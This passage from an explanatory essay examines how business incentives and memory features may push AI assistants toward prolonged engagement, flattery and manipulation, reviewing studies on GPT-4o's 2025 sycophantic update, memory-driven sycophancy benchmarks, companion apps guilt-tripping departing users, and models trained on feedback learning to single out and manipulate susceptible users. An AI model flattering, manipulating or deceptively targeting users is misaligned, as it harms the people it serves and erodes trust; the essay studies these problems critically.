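| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

Her use doubles while her net benefit falls to zero. If the assistant became any more moreish, she would stop using it. A company that tracked only the number of replies would see that number rise steadily and then lose her without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only moreishness, the setting that maximizes use always leaves the user with no net benefit.

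The company in this model wants to make its users as well off as possible, but it can observe only their behavior and takes longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction. Changing how the company earns money would not correct that mistake.

A product can also increase use by taking longer to do what the user came for, even if the user has no impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. In the example above, the five replies are worth a total of 10 to the woman. If the assistant delivered the same value in two replies, she would use it less and her net benefit would rise from 5 to 8. This problem may matter more for assistants than for feeds, because people often open an assistant to get something done.

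Use is a good guide to users' interests if no item strongly tempts them to keep going and every item has about the same value. A longer session then means that the user had more to gain. Assistants don't obviously meet the second condition, since one reply can settle a question while another only asks what the user would like to know next.

Memory can make replies both more valuable and harder to leave. Suppose that in the same example the value of a reply rises from 2 toward 3 as *p* rises from 0 toward 1. The woman's net benefit then climbs from 5 to a peak of about 6.5 at about six replies, and falls to zero at about 14.5. The increase up to about six replies is good for her, but a company that counts replies has no reason to stop there.

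The model fits a feed better than a conversation in one respect. The next video in a feed can start by itself, but a user has to type something to get another reply from an assistant. Having to type gives the deliberate self a chance to intervene. A reply that ends with an offer the user can accept by typing "yes" removes much of that chance.

### When the company knows what will appeal to a user

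Kleinberg and colleagues describe a company that misreads its users, whereas *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) describes one that understands them very well. The company offers a user one product at a time, and she learns from experience whether it is good. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that she cannot see their faults at first. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, and she then discovers the fault at a rate γ, so she learns of it after an average of 1/ρ + 1/γ. If the gloss lasts two years on average and the fault then takes an average of one month to discover, she finds out after an average of 25 months.

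The company can tell from data about similar people which products will be glossy for her, and this can help or harm her. Suppose a product is worth $10 to her if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. She knows these odds, so she will pay $5 for a new product. The company can rule out the glossy products, and two-thirds of the rest are good.

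If gloss wears off within days, the company does best to offer a user a product without it, because she would soon stop buying a glossy one. The company's information has then raised her chance of getting a good product from one-half to two-thirds, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the helpfulness effect.

If gloss lasts for many years, the company earns more from a glossy product it knows is worthless than from one without gloss. A product without gloss has a one-in-three chance of being bad, and if it is bad, the user will find out and stop buying it. With the glossy product, she sees no trouble and becomes more confident over time, so the price she will pay rises from $5 toward $6.67. This is the manipulation effect. The company's profit goes up in both cases, so rising profit from user data doesn't show whether users are gaining or losing.

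The product can be advice as well as something for sale. A user learns on the first night whether the hotel her assistant recommended is noisy. It may take her ten years to notice that a savings plan had high fees, and she will probably never know how her life would have gone if she had taken a job she turned down on the assistant's advice. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), a longer version of the paper, includes examples such as credit cards with delayed costs and ads for beauty products that reach people at vulnerable moments.

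All this depends on users not realizing how much the company knows. If the woman knew, she could treat any surprising offer as a warning, and the company could no longer exploit its knowledge. The assumption is plausible for assistants, since some users believe that an assistant's memory ends with the conversation.

Acemoglu and colleagues also find that when gloss lasts, adding products can make users worse off, at least if there are already many products and users have no strong opinions about them. This is because the company has more chances to find something that appeals to users for the wrong reasons. An assistant has even more options than a shop with a fixed catalog, because it can word the same recommendation in countless ways. The model contains only one company, so we can't tell from it how much a rival with better products would limit the damage.

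### One month of conversations, four ways to pay

Suppose a user has 100 conversations a month with an assistant. With style A, the assistant solves her problems in 400 turns, where a turn is one message from her and one reply. With style B, it solves the same problems but prolongs the conversations to 900 turns by giving partial answers and asking follow-up questions. Each turn costs the company $0.004 in computing. These numbers are invented.

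If each turn brings in $0.01 from ads, the company makes $0.006 per turn:

A: 400 × $0.006 = $2.40

B: 900 × $0.006 = $5.40

If the user instead pays a flat $20 a month, the extra turns bring in nothing. Style A costs the company $1.60 and style B costs $3.60, so B has to earn back $2 by making her more likely to renew:

$2 ÷ $20 = 10 percentage points

This counts a renewal as one more payment of $20. Many people who renew will stay for several months, and if a renewal is worth $100 in total, the threshold is much lower:

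$2 ÷ $100 = 2 percentage points

The table also includes a 5% sales commission, for a user who buys $100 of goods a month through the assistant, and a price of $0.01 per turn for customers who pay by use.

| Who pays | Profit with A | Profit with B | When B is more profitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers, $0.01 a turn | $2.40 | $5.40 | Unless the user leaves sooner or starts fewer conversations |
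| The user, $20 a month | $18.40 | $16.40 | If renewals rise by more than 10 points, or 2 points if each is worth $100 |
| Merchants, 5% of sales | $3.40 | $1.40 | If it leads to more than $40 in extra purchases |
| The user or her employer, $0.01 a turn | $2.40 | $5.40 | As long as the customer accepts a bill of $9 instead of $4 |

Advertising gives a company the most direct incentive to prolong conversations, but only if a turn earns more than it costs. ChatGPT's ads currently bring in about $2.50 a year per weekly user, or roughly $0.0005 a turn for someone with 400 turns a month. At the computing cost in the example, the company would lose money on every additional turn. If OpenAI met its advertising goal for 2030, ads would bring in about $0.017 a turn, and prolonging conversations would be profitable. The extra turns would probably earn less than the average, though, because advertisers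 have little use for exchanges such as a follow-up question about how the user slept.

Payment by use gives the company the same profit as advertising, but the customer gets a bill. A business that pays $9 for work that a competitor does for $4 can notice the difference and switch. The user of a free assistant gets no bill for the 500 extra turns, which take up her time instead. The bill protects customers only if they compare the cost of each solved problem, because the two styles will seem to cost the same if they compare the price per turn.

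When a company earns commissions, its revenue depends less on how long users talk to the assistant than on what they buy. At a 5% commission, recommending a $300 hotel instead of a $200 one earns the company $5 more, even if the conversation is no longer. If merchants take back the commission when a customer gets a refund, the company has less reason to recommend a hotel that will disappoint her. But the risk of refunds does little to discourage it from recommending a bad savings plan whose faults take ten years to appear.

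Under a subscription, extra use costs the company money, which gives it a reason to solve problems quickly but also tempts it to do too little. If the assistant gave up after 200 turns and left some problems unsolved, the company would save $0.80 compared with style A. This would be profitable unless renewals fell by more than 4 percentage points, or 0.8 points if each renewal was worth $100.

The company still has a financial incentive to encourage attachment, because a subscriber pays the same $20 whether she renews because the assistant is useful, because leaving is a nuisance, or because she has come to depend on it in the evenings. Attachment doesn't require 900 turns, either. An assistant that solved her problems in 400 turns and flattered her throughout would cost no more than style A, so any resulting gain in renewals would be profit. Cost also becomes less of a deterrent to long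 conversations as computing gets cheaper. If the cost per turn fell by 90%, style B would need to raise renewals by only 1 point to break even, or 0.2 points with the higher renewal value.

Many companies sell both subscriptions and ads, so the two incentives affect each other. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a company without competitors that chooses each plan's quality, price and amount of advertising. Ads can make it worthwhile to offer a useful service to people who would otherwise get none. But they can also make the middle plans worse. Subscribers to the ad-free plan then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service, even though they never see an ad.

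Advertising could raise or lower the quality of answers. Ji and colleagues assume that better answers make ads more valuable, partly because a more capable assistant can match ads to what the user needs. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) describes an opposing effect. As ads become more profitable, a platform gives more people access to more of its service. Improving quality then also makes the cheaper options more attractive to people who might have paid for the expensive ones, so the company gains less from improving it.

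### Companies optimize what they can count

A company can fill in every column of the table from its own records, but those records do not show what the user gained. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* why such a gap matters even when everyone involved means well.

"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or creative thinking. Because teachers have limited time and attention, a bonus for test scores can draw them away from what the tests measure poorly, so they may work harder and still teach worse. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. In some cases the best contract pays a fixed wage and ignores test scores,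 even if the scores are accurate. This works only if teachers care enough to teach well without a bonus.

An AI company might measure the share of answers that get a thumbs-up and the number of people who use the product each day, but not whether people are still glad of its advice a month later. If managers promote product teams for increasing daily use, a team that shortens conversations has to explain why its numbers fell. The problem can be worse when a company uses ratings to train a language model. A teacher with a badly designed bonus may still encourage curiosity out of professional pride, but training on ratings favors whatever gets a thumbs-up.

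Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks for pay tied closely to results and another does the rest for a steadier wage. An assistant's work is hard to divide this way because the same reply produces both the rating and the advice. A company could still have a separate team check the advice, as long as that team's pay didn't depend on daily use.

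Some evidence suggests that immediate reactions are a poor guide to the quality of advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants reported being 13% more likely to use an assistant again for similar questions after it had responded sycophantically. The study measured intentions rather than actual return visits, but a company that judged its assistant by return visits might well be rewarding sycophancy too.

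Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem either. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that people's stated wishes may differ from what they prefer in use. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest combining surveys with usage records, although surveys produce far less data. If people who stay longer report being less satisfied, the product is probably moreish. Longer sessions are also a warning sign when fewer people use the product at all.

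Retention is much easier to measure. If about 80% of subscribers renew, a company can usually detect a difference of 2 percentage points by comparing two groups of roughly 6,000 people each. Style B becomes profitable at that difference when a renewal is worth $100. To find out whether subscribers in the second group wished they had spent less time with the assistant, the company would have to ask them.

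### Why profit might still favor users

The calculations so far compare a single month, which favors style B. With ads, a user who leaves after 12 months of style B has earned the company $64.80. Style A earns the same if she stays for 27 months. It also matches style B's monthly profit if its efficiency leads her to have 225 conversations a month instead of 100. Both are plausible for a product that can help with almost anything.

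Users who get poor service are more likely to leave when a company has competitors. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides before each answer whether to include an ad. The company should include one only if the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Competition therefore makes ad-free answers more worthwhile. In simulations, companies that relied heavily on ads earned more at first but lost users, and switching to ad-free answers later did not make up for the loss.

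This result assumes that too many ads drive people away. Flattery and follow-up questions may not, since users don't necessarily find them annoying. Competition protects users only if they recognize which assistant serves them better and switching is worth the trouble.

What the companies compete for also matters. *Addictive Platforms* (2022), a paper published by the Bank of Canada, examines platforms that can make their services more addictive, which makes them less worthwhile to join but harder to stop using. When attention is scarce, more competition can lead each platform to make its service more addictive to take time from the others. Being able to charge users can reduce that pressure. The argument from competition is therefore stronger for companies that compete for subscriptions than for those that compete for hours of use.

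One well-documented scandal could damage the reputation of a company with hundreds of millions of users and cost it more than style B would earn, but somebody first has to discover the problem and trace it to the company. One user can't tell whether her conversations are longer than they need to be. Researchers can compare thousands of conversations, but personalization makes problems harder to identify, because an answer that looks biased may simply suit the person who received it.

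Business customers have more power than individuals because they buy in bulk and can test competing products on the same tasks. If a company sells the same language model to businesses and consumers, improvements made for demanding customers can also benefit everyone else. For that to happen, businesses have to measure results rather than how much their employees like the product, and the company has to keep the model's behavior the same in both versions. It could easily instruct the consumer version to be chattier. An employer that wants accurate spreadsheets also has little reason to test how the assistant responds to lonely users.

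Advertising also gives companies a reason to keep users' trust. An ad beside an answer is worth more if people trust the assistant enough to ask it what to buy, and personalized ads need users who are willing to share information. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed advertising for a product they had asked about. A company that pushed ads too hard could lose the information that makes them valuable. But this gives it a reason to avoid only the bias that users notice, because a slightly worse recommendation that nobody detects reduces neither trust nor advertising revenue.

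*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence for the optimistic view. The researchers sent 54 language models from eight companies 60 opening messages in which users said which way they were leaning on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But the researchers found no significant increase in sycophancy since 2024, whereas newer models should be more sycophantic if companies were gradually learning that flattery is profitable. In their main experiment, with 1,500 participants, people rated an assistant instructed to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

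This doesn't contradict the study in which most people chose the sycophantic assistant, because the alternatives there were neutral or challenging, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary version was already sycophantic. People may enjoy some agreement but dislike more than that, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that companies may already have found the preferred level. If so, the market would keep sycophancy from growing but wouldn't reduce it to what users would endorse on reflection. The 60 messages also came without any history, so the comparison across companies cannot show what happens when an assistant has a year of history with a user.

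## Does memory make assistants more flattering or harder to put down?

A year of history records what a user believes and how she likes to see herself, so an assistant with access to it could flatter her more effectively than a stranger could. If flattery also made her use the assistant more, the provider would have a commercial reason to keep the flattery. This argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: memory causes flattery, flattery increases use, and companies choose flattery for that reason. A failed ChatGPT update in 2025, which OpenAI described in unusual detail, bears on all three.

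### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

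The fault arose in training. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

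An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks about a business plan. One reply points out a serious flaw, and another praises the plan. The main signal gives the critical reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, but users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.95.

| Weight of users' ratings | Critical reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.74 |

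At the higher weight, training favors flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the main signal still prefers the critical reply.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. A small number of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

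OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when trials with users look good. These are sensible changes, and the quick reversal suggests the company didn't want a model this flattering. But the episode shows that a company can select for flattery by releasing the version that users rate more highly, which sounds harmless.

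One change in OpenAI's update was better use of memory. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Outside researchers have since tested memory's effect on sycophancy more directly.

### What happens when a model reads stored beliefs

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 200 test cases for sycophancy. Each combines a list of memories about an invented user with a question the assistant should answer without deferring to the user's beliefs. A typical failure would be to recommend mounted animals for a lodge because the user thinks taxidermy is honorable. The researchers gave the memories and questions to 18 models, had another model score the answers from 1 to 5, and counted 3 or more as a failure.

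The median failure rate was 97.8%, counting a case as failed if any of three answers failed. That standard makes sense for rare and dangerous errors but exaggerates how often a user would see one. For the first answer alone, the median was still about 87%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on the first answer in 36% of cases and on at least one of three answers in 59%.

Two comparisons show that the memories caused many of the failures. When the researchers removed them, the average failure rate for five models fell to about 30%. When they replaced each user's memories with those from another test case, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The failures therefore depended on the particular beliefs in memory, not just on the presence of a list.

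PersistBench is good evidence that stored beliefs can distort answers, but its failure rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in everyday conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept the ones that did. The scoring is also imperfect, since the judge and a human agreed on whether the model had failed in only 78% of 50 answers.

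### Agreement and mirroring

An assistant can agree with a user too readily, or it can mirror her views by explaining a subject from her point of view without saying she is right. Jain, Park and colleagues at MIT and Penn State tested for both in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They had 38 students from US colleges use a chatbot for two weeks and collected an average of 90 messages from each.

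To measure agreement, the researchers adapted ten dilemmas from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong. Five models gave advice with no background, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile condensed from those conversations. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

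| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

In three of the five models, a short profile raised agreement far more than the full conversations it was based on. Jain and colleagues suspect that the increase came more from the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer than from the facts in the profile. Two other results fit that explanation. Agreement didn't depend on how accurately a model had understood the student's personality, and conversations unrelated to the student also made some models more agreeable.

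The students also rated political mirroring, or how closely two models' explanations of policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes matched their own views. Past conversations alone made no significant difference. But when those conversations had given a model a very accurate picture of a student's politics, mirroring was a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale than when the model could infer nothing about the student's politics. A profile may therefore make an assistant less critical of a user even if it contains only her job and hobbies, but political mirroring seems to require information that reveals her politics.

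The students used only one chatbot, and the researchers built the profiles with their own simple method because companies don't make their memory features available for this kind of test. The increases could be much larger or smaller in ChatGPT or Gemini. The researchers also didn't test how memory profiles affect mirroring.

In a larger study from Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and sent them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science, math and coding lowered the rate slightly.

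That increase is much smaller than the one in PersistBench, as expected, because PersistBench kept only cases that models failed. It ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, the profile's average effect fell to 3.9 points. An assistant that puts a summary of the user next to every question may therefore flatter more than one that puts the same summary further from the question.

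### How memory can lose a correction

Suppose the woman training for a half-marathon tells an assistant that running through pain will strengthen her knee, and the assistant explains why it won't. If the software then stores "Believes running through pain strengthens joints", it has saved her mistake without the correction.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, found that memory systems can lead a model to adopt a user's mistakes. The researchers, from the AI company Writer, generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They then asked a model a question on the same subject, giving it either the whole conversation or only what a memory system had extracted. For questions the model had answered correctly with no background, they measured how often it switched to the user's error.

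When given the whole conversation, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions. With memories from three commercial systems, it switched on between 18% and 41%. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose much less, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Whether the user had accepted the correction made a large difference. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, the average rate on moral questions for the memory system Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

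The same process also helped when the user had been right and the model wrong, correcting most of the model's errors on moral questions. Memory pulled the answers toward the user's view whether or not the user was right. The memory systems tested are products that developers add to their own applications, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT or Claude loses a correction. Storing the assistant's replies along with the user's statements, or summarizing the whole exchange, reduced the problem.

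Other remedies make memory less useful. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems and found that all seven made two models less accurate on factual questions. One of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered 74% correctly without memory and between 56% and 63% with it. Telling the model to use memory only when appropriate helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points on questions that called for a personalized answer. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made results worse.

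Pulipaka and colleagues found an even sharper tradeoff when they showed models only memories that closely matched the question. The strictest filter cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14% but raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. A company that filtered memory this strictly would have little reason to offer it. The researchers' most effective written instructions did better by telling models to use relevant facts but never to treat a user's opinions as established truth. But the improvement came mainly from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three other models remained highly sycophantic.

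### Does it keep people using the assistant?

These tests measure answers, not whether anyone comes back for more. On that question, the experiments with sycophantic assistants gave mixed results.

The most direct evidence on memory comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. For some participants, chosen at random, the model could use their earlier chats. Access to those chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful participants found the model.

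That result counts against the idea that memory alone makes an assistant irresistible. But participants talked about assigned emotional or political subjects, so they had little chance to benefit from memory that saves someone from explaining a project again. They also followed a schedule, so the researchers couldn't see whether memory would have made them return more often.

The model's personality mattered more. Kirk and colleagues adjusted its internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning that it used humor, simulated emotion and showed signs of personal interest in the user. These behaviors only partly overlap with flattery. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but not more helpful. They also reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended.

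The relationship-seeking versions lost some of their appeal over the month, even as people grew more attached to them. They were 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were more appealing than the most intense ones. People became sadder at parting over the month, and four weeks of use did not discernibly improve their psychological and social health. A company that tested such a personality for a day would overestimate how much people would like it after a month. OpenAI made much the same mistake with GPT-4o.

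*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT, this time with ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

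This doesn't show that heavier use caused those outcomes. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot but not how long people used it, so someone having a bad month could have felt lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that participants received $100 for completing the study. They used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, which suggests that most of them did not find it hard to put down.

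The trial also shows why time spent is a poor measure of dependence. People who used the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day on ChatGPT, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who used text. But among people who spent the same amount of time on it, those who used the expressive voice were less dependent. The trial did not test memory.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance rather than help with tasks, provide clearer evidence of techniques that prolong use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of these apps with 1,200 farewells. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases the companion replied with an emotional appeal, such as guilt-tripping the user for leaving or hinting that it had something to share.

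In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained the effect. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would therefore count people who stayed to argue as more engaged. But the same tactics threatened retention, because they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

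Apps also have limited opportunity to use these tactics, since people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations across the three sets the researchers examined. The tactics don't depend on long-term memory, since they appeared after four exchanges with a new user. Memory could make them more personal, for instance if a companion mentioned that the user is alone that evening, but the study doesn't show that apps do this.

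Longer studies are harder to interpret because people drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a companion app, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained AI companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The researchers adjusted for dropouts, but they did not assign anyone to use the app, so other changes in people's lives could explain part of the link. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey (108 people) had stopped using chatbots altogether.

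### Do companies choose flattery?

Many companies that make companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and ads, so they have a motive to delay users' goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues didn't establish that anyone at these companies had ordered this behavior. A model that plays a clingy partner may beg the user to stay simply because that suits the character. But a company that measures the effect on users and leaves the behavior in place has chosen to keep it, whatever it originally intended.

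Training on users' reactions could also produce manipulation without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Safety training or filtering out bad answers with another model helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

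There is no public evidence that a commercial assistant has learned to single out susceptible users in this way. GPT-4o is the closest known case because OpenAI trained it on users' ratings, but it reportedly flattered people in general. The experiment still matters for products with memory because a model that can read months of notes about someone's fears has more information for judging whether she is susceptible than one that sees only a single message. Tests on average users would also miss behavior aimed at one person in 50.

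But people don't always rate flattering answers higher. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgments of the kind companies use in training. In the collection with the strongest preference for agreement, people chose the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, with the rest tied. In the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference was also for agreeing with claims that deserved agreement. A company can therefore train on ratings without getting the April 2025 result, but much depends on how it collects and uses them.

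Companies also say they are working against these problems. In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares more about whether people finish what they came to do than about how long they spend, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Anthropic added optional break reminders and quiet hours to Claude in 2026. Users can easily dismiss such reminders, which also do nothing to prevent flattering answers early in a session.

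Tests of the answers themselves are more informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that sycophancy was less common with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Outside tests also suggest progress. GPT-5.2 failed 59% of cases in PersistBench, compared with 88% for GPT-4o. The profiles that Jain and colleagues used did not make GPT-5.1 significantly more agreeable. OpenAI would have had good reason not to reduce flattery if it were essential to keeping customers.

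Progress has been uneven across companies. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 failed every PersistBench case over three tries. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 or the memory features people use. A low score on a test without memory is also weak reassurance for users whose assistant reads a summary of them before each answer.

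## Can a profile be used to change what people believe, buy or pay?

Flattery mostly leaves a user's opinions and plans unchanged. A company can also earn money by changing them, for instance if its assistant persuades a user to book the hotel that pays the higher commission. How much a stored profile would help depends on how well an AI model can change people's minds, and on how much better it does with information about the person.

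### A reminder and a sales pitch

In December the woman training for the half-marathon tells her assistant that she wants to hire a running coach if she ever misses two weeks of training. In January she misses two weeks. The assistant reminds her of what she said and suggests an online coach who charges $40 a month.

Now suppose she never said this, but her profile records that she tends to buy things late at night after arguing with her sister. The assistant waits for such a night, then recommends the same coach at the same price and adds that this would be a good moment to take control of something.

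Both messages use stored information, and the coach might be good for her in either case. The first is persuasion, because what she said in December is a reason to hire the coach. The second is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. The argument with her sister has no bearing on whether she needs a coach, but it makes her less likely to think the purchase over.

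Legal definitions of manipulation differ, but a simple check is whether the message would still work if the assistant explained its timing. A reminder would still work if the assistant added "You said you'd want a coach by now", but a sales pitch would fail if the assistant added "You spend more when you're upset". Responding to distress isn't always manipulative. If an assistant gives someone in despair a crisis line number, the despair is the reason for the suggestion.

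Most experiments can't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, because they measure how much people's beliefs or behavior change, but not why. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier studies did not track how often models used manipulative cues. A large effect in such a study may come from good arguments.

### Does knowing someone make an argument more persuasive?

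Early results suggested that profiles can make messages more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied live debates rather than messages. They recruited 900 people for 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to be more convincing.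 Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent's side were 81% higher than in debates between two people without such facts. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The article concluded that personal information had made GPT-4 more persuasive.

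That conclusion depends on comparing GPT-4 with personal information to GPT-4 without it, and the researchers had miscalculated the difference. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase in odds at 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128%, so personal information may have done nothing or more than doubled the odds. The result is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04).

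A much larger study gives a more precise answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues and measured agreement on a 100-point scale. They tried personalization in three ways:

- They added the person's initial opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
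- They trained models on earlier conversations combined with such explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and none of the three methods added more than 1. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. That 2.3-point difference is about five times the average effect of personalization. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

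After the correction, the two studies barely conflict. With only 150 debates in each group, Salvi and colleagues could not have detected an effect as small as 0.43 points. If personalization did help more in their debates, the format may be the reason. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its choice of argument mattered. In the larger study, conversations ran for up to ten turns, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims in each when told to use information, so almost anybody would probably find at least one that suited them. This explanation is a guess, since the studies also differed in their models, countries and measures of opinion.

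Newer models have not reversed the pattern. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to judge a flood-protection budget for an invented city. Experts recommended the budget, and an assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against them. It gave everyone the same arguments, but explained them to some participants through analogies from their job, studies or hobbies.

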